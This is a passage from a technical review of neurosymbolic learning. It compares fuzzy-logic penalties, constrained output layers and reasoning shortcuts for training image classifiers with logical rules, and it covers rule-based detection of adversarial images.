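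The first task uses sums such as 5 + 2 = 07, each shown as a row of four photographs from CIFAR-10, whose ten categories stand for the ten digits. There are a hundred rules of the form "if the first picture is a 5 and the second a 2, then the third is a 0 and the fourth a 7". If all digits are equally common, each premise is true of only one sum in a hundred, so conditions are nearly ideal for implication bias.

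The second task uses CIFAR-100, where every image has a class and a superclass. The rules have the form "shark → fish". The table shows mean accuracy over five runs.

| Loss for the rules | CIFAR-10 sums, 1 label per class | CIFAR-100 class, 10 labels per class | CIFAR-100 superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | not reported | 0.452 | 0.767 |
| Fuzzy (Reichenbach) | 0.19 | 0.445 | 0.759 |
| Semantic loss | 0.68 | 0.431 | 0.746 |
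| Reduced bias, hinge | 0.86 | 0.456 | 0.775 |
| Reduced bias, L2 | 0.86 | 0.454 | 0.770 |
| Reduced bias, L2 + hinge | 0.83 | 0.451 | 0.765 |

The difference is very large on the sums. The fuzzy loss scored 0.19 with both one and eight labels per class, so too few labels can't be the main reason it failed. In their discussion, He and colleagues describe L2 as the weakest of the three versions, but it tied for first place on this task.

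The jump from 0.19 to 0.86 probably overstates what the remedy adds to a well-chosen fuzzy loss. He and colleagues computed the fuzzy loss as 1 − log₂(1 + truth value), which multiplies the gradient by a factor only 1.6 times as large on the violation above as on an irrelevant image. With −log(truth value), the ratio is 4.8. Van Krieken and colleagues had already recommended this second form after comparing ways to combine examples, and for single rules it is the same as the semantic loss, so 0.68 is the fairer baseline. The choice of λ may also matter. He and colleagues selected the best of six values for the semantic loss but report the same λ, 0.7, for the fuzzy and reduced-bias losses. Squaring makes any loss between 0 and 1 smaller, so the same λ does not give the rules the same weight.

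The CIFAR-100 task is much closer to the case of concepts and classes, because "shark → fish" has the same form as "bird → wing". The best reduced-bias loss gained 0.4 points over training without rules. The standard deviation between runs was also about 0.4 points for both methods, so with five runs each, the gain is less than two standard errors. The ordinary fuzzy loss was 0.7 points worse than training without rules. With one label per class, the results are similar, at 0.230 without rules and 0.236 with the best reduced-bias loss.

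He and colleagues blame the weakness of the rules. The label "fish" doesn't determine which kind of fish a picture shows, whereas three digits in a sum determine the fourth. Most class-to-concept rules are similarly weak, since a visible wing could belong to a bird, a bat or an aeroplane. They also used a λ of only 0.002, so neither the bias nor the remedy could have had much effect.

Van Krieken's dissertation, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), lists the reduced-bias loss as a continuation of the raven analysis. The two studies are compatible because lowering the premise is usually correct for a given example but still harmful overall if nothing keeps the premise on where it should be.

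### Replacing the arrow with a double arrow

In principle, a network can't satisfy an equivalence just by switching the premise off. Under Blue ↔ Circle, a network that recognises circles but never predicts blue breaks the rule on every circle, so the loss raises "blue" there. The loss for an implication never raises the premise.

Clark's completion is a standard way to make this replacement in logic programming. It collects all the rules with the same conclusion and assumes that the conclusion is true only if at least one of their premises is true. "Shark → fish" and "aquarium fish → fish" become "fish ↔ shark or aquarium fish".

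The assumption fails if a rule is missing. If nobody wrote down "trout → fish", the completed rule implies that a trout is not a fish, and training will either lower the "fish" output on pictures of trout or raise the "shark" output. The original one-way rules were incomplete but true. When He and colleagues removed rules from the addition task, completion did not stop accuracy from falling as they removed more. They conclude that completion had introduced false information.

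They give a second reason, which applies even to complete lists. In Łukasiewicz logic, "or" adds up the values of the alternatives and caps the sum at 1. Twenty alternatives at 0.05 each therefore make the "or" fully true, even though the network scores each one as unlikely.

A hand-written rule about birds would have to list enough alternatives to cover every view in which the network should recognise a bird. A learned explanation function has an advantage because training can extend the list.

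### Failures without irrelevant examples

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, removed all labels for the digit 6 from MNIST and instead gave the network the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6. Five existing methods, including the semantic loss, satisfied the rule on 44% to 97% of the sixes, but only by not classifying the rotated image as a 9. They classified none of the sixes correctly.

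Takemura and Inoue (2026) repeated the test in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, applying the rule only to images of sixes. Most methods still failed. Without the rule, the network classified 67% of the upside-down sixes as nines. With the semantic loss, it classified none of them as nines but still recognised no sixes, and its overall accuracy fell from 88.4% to 76.1%.

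The labels may explain this. Every labelled image shows a digit other than 6, so the task loss trains the "6" output to stay off. Suppose that on the rotated image the "6" output is 0.01 and the "9" output is 0.9, and that both are sigmoids. The Reichenbach loss then pushes the logit for "9" down with a gradient of size 0.089 and the logit for "6" up with one of size 0.009. Training switches off the premise, "9", because its gradient is ten times larger. Shrinking small losses would not help, because the loss on these images is large.

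To address this, Li and colleagues learn how the rule should hold for each example. They rewrite A → B as "not A, or B", give each alternative a weight, and train the weights along with the network. They also replace the fixed λ with one that adapts during training. Their network recognised 97.7% of the sixes and reached 98.8% accuracy overall. But the weighted formula favours whichever alternative is closer to being true, which can easily be "not A" early in training.

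When Takemura and Inoue ran this method, it recognised 0% of the sixes. They trained on 10,000 examples for five epochs, which may have been too short for the weights to settle, but a result that goes from 97.7% to zero in another laboratory's set-up is not a dependable fix. Two other methods did learn the digit:

| Method | Sixes recognised, MNIST | Nines recognised, reversed task | Sixes recognised, USPS |
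|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.7% | 96.2% | 56.6% |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 92.3% | 65.6% | 42.4% |

USPS is another collection of handwritten digits, and DeepStochLog is an earlier system that combines neural networks with probabilistic grammars. Takemura and Inoue credit their result to a direct link between each network output and one logical statement. They also point out that NeurASP, another system with such a link, recognised no sixes, so the link can't be enough on its own. Their loss formula doesn't explain the success either, so it is still unclear why the method learns the 6. For a single implication, the formula reduces to −log(1 − max{0, x − y}), which is the Łukasiewicz penalty inside a logarithm. When the rule is broken, this loss pushes the premise down as strongly as it pushes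 the conclusion up.

### Blocking the gradient into the premise

The most direct remedy is to let training on the rule adjust only the rule's conclusion. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* for a network that turns pictures of a simple grid game into concepts such as "agent in this cell" and "wall in that cell". One of their rules is that if the agent moves right and stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. The network could satisfy this rule by never detecting the agent. To prevent this, they treat the premise as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so the rule can only raise the network's output for "wall".

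Blocking the premise's gradient looks like the mistake that made the Gödel implication the worst performer on MNIST, but the formulas Andreoni and colleagues use treat irrelevant examples differently. When the premise is at 0.1 and the conclusion at 0, Gödel still raises the conclusion at full strength. The new formulas give the conclusion little or no gradient in that case, so blocking the premise leaves the rule nearly inactive. Van Krieken, who also co-wrote the new paper, had warned with his colleagues in the longer 2020 study that removing premise gradients did not seem to be the solution, since those gradients are usually correct. The new paper reports much more accurate concepts than two competing systems, but that result is for the complete design, which includes several other training techniques.

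With blocking, a rule can only raise its conclusion, so it has the opposite trivial solution, a conclusion that is always on. If Bird → Wing were the only training for the "wing" detector, the detector's output would rise on every bird and nothing would lower it on teapots. In the grid game, other rules discourage this. Under one, the agent and a wall can't occupy the same cell. Under another, an agent moving right reaches the next cell if there is no wall in it. A network that detected walls everywhere would break the first rule wherever it detected the agent, and would wrongly predict that the agent never moves.

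## Rules fixed in advance: penalties compared with output layers that cannot break them

People wrote the rules of the grid game before training, just as they wrote "shark → fish" for CIFAR-100. A penalty can discourage violations of such a rule during training, or an output layer can compute the final outputs so that they can't violate it. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026), a paper on generative networks, describes penalties as a soft signal and notes that each method with a hard guarantee covers only a specific class of constraints.

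Both approaches face the problem from the previous section. If a network predicts a bird but no wing, either the bird prediction or the wing prediction has to change, and the rule Bird → Wing doesn't determine which.

### Rules about parts and animals as penalties

An early example is Logic Tensor Networks, a method for training networks on fuzzy-logic formulas. *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2017) applied it to PASCAL-Part with rules such as "a part of a cat is a tail or a muzzle". On indoor objects, the method reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.800, against 0.756 for the object detector that supplied its inputs, but the detector scored higher by 0.050 on animals and 0.037 on vehicles.

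Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, used rules on the same photographs, with the 64 classes of the class-driven experiments. Most of their rules lead from a part to the objects that can have it, for example

Beak → Bird

Handlebar → Bicycle ∨ Motorbike.

Others lead from an object to its parts, such as "a motorbike has a visible wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle".

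They turn each rule into a loss by multiplying truth values. For Beak → Bird, the loss is beak × (1 − bird), which is again the Reichenbach loss. For the second rule, it is handlebar × (1 − bicycle) × (1 − motorbike). If these three outputs are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the loss is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38. The constraint loss sums the rule losses for each image and averages these sums over all training images, labelled or not.

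To discourage networks from satisfying the rules vacuously, Melacci and colleagues added a rule that at least one object must be present and gave it ten times the weight of the others. This excludes a network that never detects anything, but it doesn't prevent an individual detector from always being off. For example, a network can satisfy the added rule by detecting birds even if its beak output is always off.

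On PASCAL-Part, 30% of the training images had labels, and 70% of the labels on those images were missing. The table compares three values of λ for a network with only its last layer trained. The constraint loss is averaged over the test images, and the other columns are F1 scores in per cent.

| λ | Constraint loss | F1, all 64 classes | F1, the 20 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.73 | 69.5 | 73.8 |
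| 0.1 | 1.74 | 70.0 | 75.9 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

With λ = 0.1, the rules helped slightly. With λ = 1, the network violated them much less, but its F1 on objects fell by 6.4 points. The overall score averages 20 objects and 44 parts, so the F1 on parts must have risen by about two points. The F1 on objects may have fallen because most of the rules have a part as the premise and an object as the conclusion, so each falsely detected handlebar raises the outputs for bicycles and motorbikes. Melacci and colleagues also attribute problems in training on this data set to false detections of small parts.

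Even at λ = 1, the predictions often break the rules. Completely breaking an ordinary rule adds 1 to an image's loss, so an average loss of 0.74 is equivalent to about three broken rules for every four test images, or fewer if the heavily weighted rule is among them.

The rules helped more on CIFAR-100. In a network with more trainable layers, they raised F1 over all 120 classes and superclasses from 59.3 to 64.0, although accuracy on the 100 classes rose only from 60.5% to 61.6%. On the same images, He and colleagues had found almost no benefit from superclass rules. But Melacci and colleagues used a far larger λ (3 instead of 0.002) and more rules. They added the reverse direction, "fish → aquarium fish, flatfish, ray, shark or trout", which makes each superclass equivalent to its list of classes, and rules that no image belongs to two classes or to two superclasses.

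### Broken rules as a sign of manipulation

The penalty applies only to the training images, and Melacci and colleagues stress that the network is not guaranteed to follow the rules on other images. They use this weakness to defend against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly to cause a wrong classification. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a motorbike until the "cat" output switches on. If the "animal" output stays off, the network violates "cat → animal", which reveals the manipulation.

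At test time, the method computes the constraint loss for each image and rejects those whose loss exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues chose the threshold so that the method rejects about 10% of ordinary validation images.

They tested this on photographs of seven animals, with 26 further outputs for attributes such as "lays eggs" and "black stripes". The rules include "an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird". The table gives the percentage accuracy on the seven animals. In the "transfer" column, the attacker knows neither the network's weights nor the rules, and develops the attack on a similar network. In the next column, the attacker knows everything and also tries to satisfy the rules. APGD-CE is a strong standard attack that uses the network's weights but not the rules.

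| Use of the rules | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Attack that uses the rules | APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 51.2 | 25.6 | 21.9 |
| Training only | 99.1 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 51.1 |
| Rejection only | 92.7 | 88.9 | 39.3 | 36.8 |
| Both | 93.2 | 98.3 | 60.7 | 66.6 |

The scores with rejection are inflated because the evaluation counts every rejected attack as a correct answer. A network that rejected everything would score 100% under attack and zero on unaltered images. Here, rejection lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about six points. Neural Rejection, a competing defence that rejects images far from the training data, lost no accuracy on unaltered images and scored 91.0% against the transfer attack and 37.3% against the attack that uses the rules. The rules are therefore a better defence here only if the network also trains on them.

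Keeping the rules secret is not enough either. Against the network that used rules only for rejection, APGD-CE did slightly more damage than the attack designed to satisfy the rules. Some of its images produced confident wrong answers that happened to satisfy them, such as a wrong animal with that animal's attributes.

This happened more often on CIFAR-100. Melacci and colleagues found that attacks often activated a wrong class together with its superclass. If the network classifies a shark as both "bed" and "furniture", for example, its output satisfies "bed → furniture". With both uses of the rules, accuracy against the attack that uses them was 37.6%, compared with 29.0% for an undefended network.

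So the containment that a penalty produces is reliable only on familiar images. A change too small for a person to notice can make the rule fail, or leave it satisfied while making both outputs wrong. The defence relies on manipulated images breaking the rule, so an output layer that enforced the rule everywhere would make the defence useless.

### Taking the maximum over the subclasses

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, built such a layer for rules of the form "subclass → parent". An ordinary network first computes a raw score for each class. The layer then sets each class's final output to the largest raw score among the class itself and all its subclasses. For sharks and fish,

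final shark = raw shark

final fish = max(raw fish, raw shark).

The final fish output can never be lower than the final shark output, so the active region of "fish" contains that of "shark" at every cut-off and on every possible image.

The layer fixes violations by raising the conclusion's score. Some earlier methods instead lowered the premise's score after training, by setting the shark output to the smaller of the two raw scores. Removing the raw fish score from the maximum would turn the implication into an equivalence, as Clark's completion does, and would likewise require a complete list of subclasses.

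Ordinary cross-entropy trains this layer badly. Take a photograph of a trout, which is a fish but not a shark, and suppose the raw scores are 0.3 for shark and 0.1 for fish. The final fish output is then 0.3, copied from the shark score, and the loss is

−ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.3).

Both terms depend on the shark score. The first shrinks as the score falls, since the trout is not a shark, and the second shrinks as the score rises, since the trout is a fish. Their gradients with respect to the shark score are 1/0.7 = 1.4 and −1/0.3 = −3.3, which add up to −1.9. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the shark score on a picture of a trout. The raw fish score gets no gradient because the maximum is the shark score.

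Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz repair this by changing the loss for classes that are present. When the label says "fish", the loss takes the maximum only over subclasses that the image also belongs to. The trout is not a shark, so the shark score no longer counts towards "fish", and the loss becomes

−ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.1).

| Raw score | Gradient with ordinary cross-entropy | Gradient with the modified loss |
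|---|---|---|
| Shark, 0.3 | −1.9 (score rises) | +1.4 (score falls) |
| Fish, 0.1 | 0 (no change) | −10 (score rises) |

On a picture of a shark, the shark score still counts for both classes. When the label is "not a fish", the loss uses the full maximum, which correctly lowers whichever score is highest.

The problem with ordinary cross-entropy gets worse in deep hierarchies. If the trout belongs to n parent classes of "shark", and the shark score h is above all their raw scores, the loss is −ln(1 − h) − n ln(h), which is lowest at h = n/(n + 1). With one parent, the network would settle at 0.5, the usual cut-off, but with ten it would settle at 0.91 and confidently report a shark. The parents' own raw scores would receive no gradient from this image.

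Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested the method on 20 data sets with between 46 and 4,166 classes. Sixteen concern gene functions, and the other four contain medical images, microalgae and emails. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. The method scored highest on 17 of the 20 data sets. Its closest competitor was HMCN-F, a neural network for hierarchies. HMCN-F's code was not public, so its scores came from the paper that introduced it. The advantage is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the median gain was only 0.004. The largest gain was on microalgae, where the score rose from 0.530 to 0.758.

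In an ablation averaged over eight of the gene data sets, training an ordinary network and correcting its outputs afterwards scored 0.225. Training with the layer in place and ordinary cross-entropy scored 0.237, and the modified loss raised this to 0.241. The wrong gradient from ordinary cross-entropy therefore lowers the score on real data, but by less than leaving the layer out of training does. In an artificial task with nine nested and overlapping classes, the modified loss raised the average from 0.938 to 0.974 and made results vary much less between runs.

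The layer also lets a network use a subclass's score to predict the parent class. In one experiment with two rectangles in a plane, class A was the smaller rectangle and class B was the area covered by either. For points in A, the final output for B always came from A's score when the rectangles did not overlap, and never did when the smaller lay inside the larger. This uses a small network efficiently, but a "fish" output may then contain no evidence beyond the scores for particular kinds of fish.

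### Probability only for allowed combinations

The maximum works for rules with one premise and one conclusion. *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2024) allows any logical formula over concepts and classes. Its network assigns a probability to each complete combination of concept and class values, and gives zero probability to combinations that break a rule.

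One of their examples has two woodpecker species, two head colours and three bill shapes, which makes twelve combinations. The rule is that a bird with a red head and a dagger-shaped or all-purpose bill is a red-headed woodpecker. This rules out the two combinations in which such a bird is a green woodpecker, and the network divides all the probability among the other ten. It computes the probability of a red head by adding up the probabilities of the combinations that include one.

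To see how this treats a violation of Bird → Wing, suppose that before the rule applies, a network gives the following probabilities, which put "bird" at 0.9 and "wing" at 0.2.

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and wing | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Bird, no wing | 0.72 | 0 |
| Wing, no bird | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Removing the forbidden combination and rescaling the others to add up to 1 lowers "bird" to 0.64 and raises "wing" to 0.71. The method changes the probabilities on both sides of the rule, and how much each one changes depends on the probabilities of the remaining combinations.

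For a one-premise rule such as "bird → wing", this guarantees containment at every cut-off, because every combination that counts towards "bird" also counts towards "wing". For a rule with several premises, thresholding each output separately can still break the rule. Suppose the rule is "beak and feathers → bird", with probability 0.4 on all three being present, 0.3 on a beak alone and 0.3 on feathers alone. Each combination obeys the rule. But "beak" and "feathers" each have probability 0.7 and "bird" only 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives a beak and feathers but no bird. Reporting the most probable combination instead avoids this.

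In one experiment, Konstantinov and Utkin trained a network with labels for three concepts but none for the class. The inputs were random points in a square. Concept 1 was on in the right half. Concept 2 was on in a horizontal band across the middle and had separate values for the strips above and below. Concept 3 was an L-shaped pattern irrelevant to the class. The class was on exactly where concepts 1 and 2 were both on, which is the right half of the band.

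They first gave it the implication "concept 1 and concept 2 → class" and report that the network could reconstruct the class from this rule. Inside the right half of the band, the concept labels push both concepts towards 1, and the rule then requires the class to be on. Outside it, the rule allows the class to be on or off, and no label favours either. If the two alternatives start out about equally probable, they will tend to stay that way, so the class output there should be near 0.5. A network that reported the class everywhere would fit the labels and the rule equally well.

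They then replaced the implication with an equivalence ("if and only if"). Of the 36 combinations of the four variables, the implication allows 33 and the equivalence allows 18, one class value for each combination of concepts. Under the equivalence, the class must be off for any point outside the target area, so it cannot always be on if the network gets the concepts right. Konstantinov and Utkin observe that concepts 1 and 2 then fully determine the shape of the class output, and that concept 3 has no effect on it. Under the implication, concept 3 could affect the shape, because the undetermined part of the class output could follow the L-shape.

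An implication taught the network only where the class must be on. An unlabelled class also needs training on where it must be off, which only the equivalence provided. This is a very favourable case, though, because the concepts were simple, fully labelled and sufficient to define the class.

A second test used 5,000 handwritten digits coloured blue or white. One class consisted of the odd blue digits and the even white digits. Networks with the rule did better than networks without it when few examples had labels, but the difference almost disappeared when half of the examples were labelled.

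The main obstacle is the number of combinations, which is 1,024 for ten yes-or-no concepts and over a billion for thirty. For larger problems, Konstantinov and Utkin propose constraining the separate probabilities, with one inequality for each part of the rule. They state that the two approaches are equivalent, but in general they aren't. Suppose that no two of "cat", "dog" and "horse" can be present together. The inequalities then require each pair of probabilities to add up to at most 1. Setting all three to 0.5 satisfies this, but their total is 1.5, and it can't exceed 1 if at most one animal can be present.

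### Projections and repairs for larger sets of rules

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) tries to keep the guarantee without listing every combination. It processes the outputs one at a time, in an order the user chooses. For each output, its layer finds the values that the rules still allow, given the values already fixed, and changes the network's probabilities just enough to make an allowed value the most probable.

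For Bird → Wing, the order in which the layer fixes the two outputs determines which one changes. If the layer fixes "bird" first and "bird" is on, "wing" must be on. If it fixes "wing" first and "wing" is off, "bird" must be off. A user who picks an order also chooses, perhaps without noticing, whether the layer raises the conclusion or lowers the premise.

This layer also has a gradient problem, similar to that of the maximum. In one of the paper's examples, a shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and another colour 0.5. The layer replaces them with 0.405 and 0.395. Apart from a small margin, both new values are the average of the old ones, so shifting probability from the wrong colour to yellow inside the network doesn't change the layer's output, and the task loss can't train the network to prefer yellow. The layer still guarantees that the output follows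 the rule, but to restore the missing gradient, Konathala and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the network's probabilities and the corrected ones.

The method scales well. On pathfinding in 30 × 30 grids from the game Warcraft, it always produced valid paths, while approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time and earlier methods with guarantees ran out of time. A valid output can still be wrong. On Sudoku, the method got 66% of boards right, compared with 25% for the best competing method that scales.

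Scale is less of a concern for most rules about concepts, because the rules are short and the same for every image. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) points out that MultiplexNet, an earlier method that guarantees its constraints hold, can't represent constraints that depend on the input. This limitation doesn't affect a rule like "for every image, bird → wing", which is the same for every input.

A simpler alternative is to train without the layer and correct the outputs afterwards. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compares methods on artificial tasks with rules of adjustable difficulty. An exact solver that finds the nearest allowed output worked better than differentiable correction layers. On tasks with yes-or-no outputs, a network that predicted the outputs one after another did best. It was not given the rules,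 but it learned them from examples and almost never broke them.

This weakens the case for hard layers when labelled examples are plentiful and all obey the rule. But "almost never" applies to inputs like those in the data, and the manipulated animals show that it can be a poor guide to other inputs. Nearest-output repair can also be ambiguous. If "bird" is on and "wing" is off, switching either one changes a single output, so both repairs are equally near.

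### What a wrong rule costs

A platypus has something like a beak and is not a bird. Suppose a training image has the labels "beak" and "not bird", and the rule is Beak → Bird. With the same simplification as in the earlier calculation of λ, where training can set the outputs freely for each image, the methods give these results:

| Method | Guarantee for Beak → Bird on new images | Best outputs for the platypus |
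|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ at most 1 | none | beak 1, bird 0 |
| Maximum over subclasses | beak never exceeds bird | both 0.5 |
| Allowed combinations | beak never exceeds bird | both 0.5 |

With the penalty, the earlier calculation applies with beak × (1 − bird) in place of f, so for λ up to 1 the loss is lowest when the outputs match the labels exactly. With either output layer, "bird" must be at least as high as "beak". If both equal b, the loss is −ln(b) − ln(1 − b), which is lowest at b = 0.5. More training on platypuses cannot improve on that, because neither layer can output the correct answer.

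Under either approach, unlabelled images provide no labels to correct a wrong rule. *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Reasoning* (Diligenti, Giannini and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a penalty method that assumes the supplied rules are correct with Deep Logic Models, which adjust the parameters of the reasoning part during training. Adjusting these parameters makes the use of the rules more flexible, but reduces the control that people wanted when they fixed the rules.

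To test faulty rules on the animal photographs, Melacci and colleagues altered four rules, added four false ones, or weakened the conclusions of four. Each change lowered the accuracy of the network trained on the rules. Rejecting inputs that violated the rules still helped, because violations of the many correct rules outweighed the faulty ones. Rejection worked better in a network that had not trained on the faulty rules.

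Weakening the conclusions did the most harm. One altered rule was that a white hoofed animal with black stripes is "a zebra or a tiger", which is still true of every zebra. But its loss is premise × (1 − zebra) × (1 − tiger). If the premise is 1, "zebra" is 0.6 and "tiger" is 0.1, this loss raises "zebra" with strength 0.9 and "tiger" with strength 0.4. Training on a logically true rule can therefore push a network towards a false answer. The altered rule also no longer penalises a network that calls the zebra a tiger.

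Many hand-written rules are true only within a data set. Among the seven animals, "a bird that flies well is an albatross" is correct because the other two birds are ostriches and penguins, but it would be wrong in a data set with eagles. A hard layer seems best suited to rules that are true by definition, such as "a shark is a fish". Rules about visible parts fail when something hides the part, so a penalty is usually safer for them.

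### Useless solutions that a guarantee leaves open

An implication holds trivially if its premise is never on or its conclusion is always on, and none of these layers changes outputs of either kind.

Taking the maximum allows another useless solution. For Bird → Wing, the final wing output would be the larger of the raw wing and bird scores. Suppose the network can't recognise wings and gives every image a raw wing score of 0.05. If the bird score is 0.9, the final wing output is also 0.9. Training on wing labels would discourage this a little, because missing the wings of bats and aeroplanes would increase the loss, but the copied score agrees with the labels on birds with visible wings. Anyone who explained "bird" by the presence of a wing would be using the bird score as evidence for itself. Inspecting the raw scores, before the layer changes them, would expose the problem.

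## When the rule holds but the concepts mean something else

A "wing" output can satisfy Bird → Wing in many ways without detecting wings, such as by copying the bird score. Suppose a self-driving car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its training images have labels for "stop" but not for the two concepts. If the "red light" detector responds to pedestrians and the "pedestrian" detector responds to red lights, the car still stops whenever it should, and the equivalence holds on every image. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, the network's explanation is a red light that isn't there.

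Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this failure a "reasoning shortcut". They define it as a case where the detectors differ from the true concepts but give the correct class labels the highest probability that any setting of the network could give them on the training set. Longer training can't remove a shortcut because it can't raise that probability further. Takemura and Inoue call such wrong meanings cognition shortcuts and distinguish them from failures like the missing digit 6, where the network satisfies the constraint without doing the task.

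The tutorial *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that a shortcut does not harm the class predictions. Problems arise when someone reads the concepts as an explanation or reuses them. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, an ambulance reuses the car's detectors with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the detectors classify pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will keep driving in an emergency even when there are people in the road.

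### 27, 64 and 108 ways to satisfy a rule

The road can be in four states: neither concept present, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. Suppose all four occur in training, only "stop" has labels, and the two detectors can respond to each state in any way. Each state has four possible responses, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign responses to states, only one of which has the right meaning.

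- Under the equivalence, both detectors must be off in the first state and at least one must be on in each of the others. This leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments.
- The concept-to-class implication restricts only the state in which the car should drive on, which leaves 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. These include the pair of detectors that never fires.
- The class-to-concept implication restricts only the three states in which the car should stop, which leaves 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108. These include the pair that is always on.

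The equivalence excludes both constant pairs but still allows 26 wrong assignments, such as swapped detectors or two copies of the "stop" output.

Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for the number of concept mappings that satisfy an equivalence. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same class, that class contributes a factor of M^M, so the total here is 1¹ × 3³ = 27. For a real driving data set with 21 concepts, the total has more than 900 digits.

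The way a system turns the rule into a loss can also make a one-way rule act like an equivalence. DeepProbLog, one of the systems Marconato and colleagues tested, computes the class from the detected concepts and divides the probability equally among the classes the rule allows. Under "pedestrian or red light → stop", if neither concept is detected, the rule allows both "stop" and "drive on", so each gets 0.5. If either detector fires, "stop" gets 1. Training therefore lowers the loss by switching a detector on for images labelled "stop" and keeping both off for the others. This selects the 27 assignments instead of the 64. The semantic loss does not narrow the set this way, because it is zero for any combination the rule allows.

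### Correct sums from wrong digits

Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on sums of two handwritten digits. Training provided the rule of addition and labels only for the sums. When one network read both digits together, between 83% and 100% of the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly had learned a shortcut, although all 100 pairs of digits occurred in training. No such run learned a shortcut when the same detector read each digit separately, because a shared detector must give two identical digits the same value, which has to be half their sum.

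Separate reading was no longer enough when training included only 16 pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. The even pairs give the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. If the detector reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, all four sums are still correct. The odd pairs allow the reverse exchange, so a network can get every sum right and every digit wrong. Solving the equations gives six consistent readings for the even digits and six for the odd ones, or 36 in total. (The paper counts 49, but one of its seven solutions on each side requires a digit outside the range 0 to 9.)

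The table shows F1 scores in per cent, first for the class (the sum or product) and then for the concepts (the digits). The lower three rows come from a smaller task with only the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). All these networks process the digits separately.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs, sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
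| with reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| with labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| with labels for 4 and 9 and an entropy term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| 3 pairs, sums only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| 3 pairs, products only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| 3 pairs, sums and products | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

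The driving data set, BDD-OIA, has 16,000 training images, four actions to predict and 21 concepts such as "green light" and "obstacle". DeepProbLog guarantees that its predictions obey the traffic rules. Trained on the actions alone, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Without those labels, the detectors had apparently learned to detect something other than the concepts they were named after, which made the action predictions slightly more accurate.

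### What the remedies rule out

The counting example shows how much each remedy helps with each kind of rule. In the fourth row, the network has a second labelled class, "both present", with a rule in the same direction as the first.

| Added to training | Equivalence | Concepts → class | Class → concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 64 | 108 |
| Concept labels where there is only a pedestrian | 9 | 16 | 36 |
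| Concept labels where there is neither | 27 | 64 | 27 |
| A second class | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| Reconstruction | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Separate processing | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but it matters which images get the labels. Under the equivalence, labels on images of empty roads add nothing, because the rule already keeps both detectors off there. Under the class-to-concept implication, the same labels remove three quarters of the assignments, because nothing else discourages a detector from always being on.

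In the biased sums, labels for 4 and 9 are enough in principle to determine the other digits. If the detector reads 4 correctly, the sum 4 + 6 determines 6, which determines 0, and so on. Yet with these labels alone, no method scored above 21.5 on the digits. The intended solution was the only perfect one, but gradient descent did not find it. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks did much better with an extra entropy term, which pushes the network to use all ten digits about equally often.

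On BDD-OIA, poor labels were part of the problem. Marconato and colleagues found many images in which the concepts needed for a left turn were labelled absent, so the network learned never to detect them. The tutorial also describes a method that needs only a few labelled examples of each concept and assigns concepts by comparing an image with those examples. According to the tutorial, both methods work on digits and synthetic scenes, but not on BDD-OIA.

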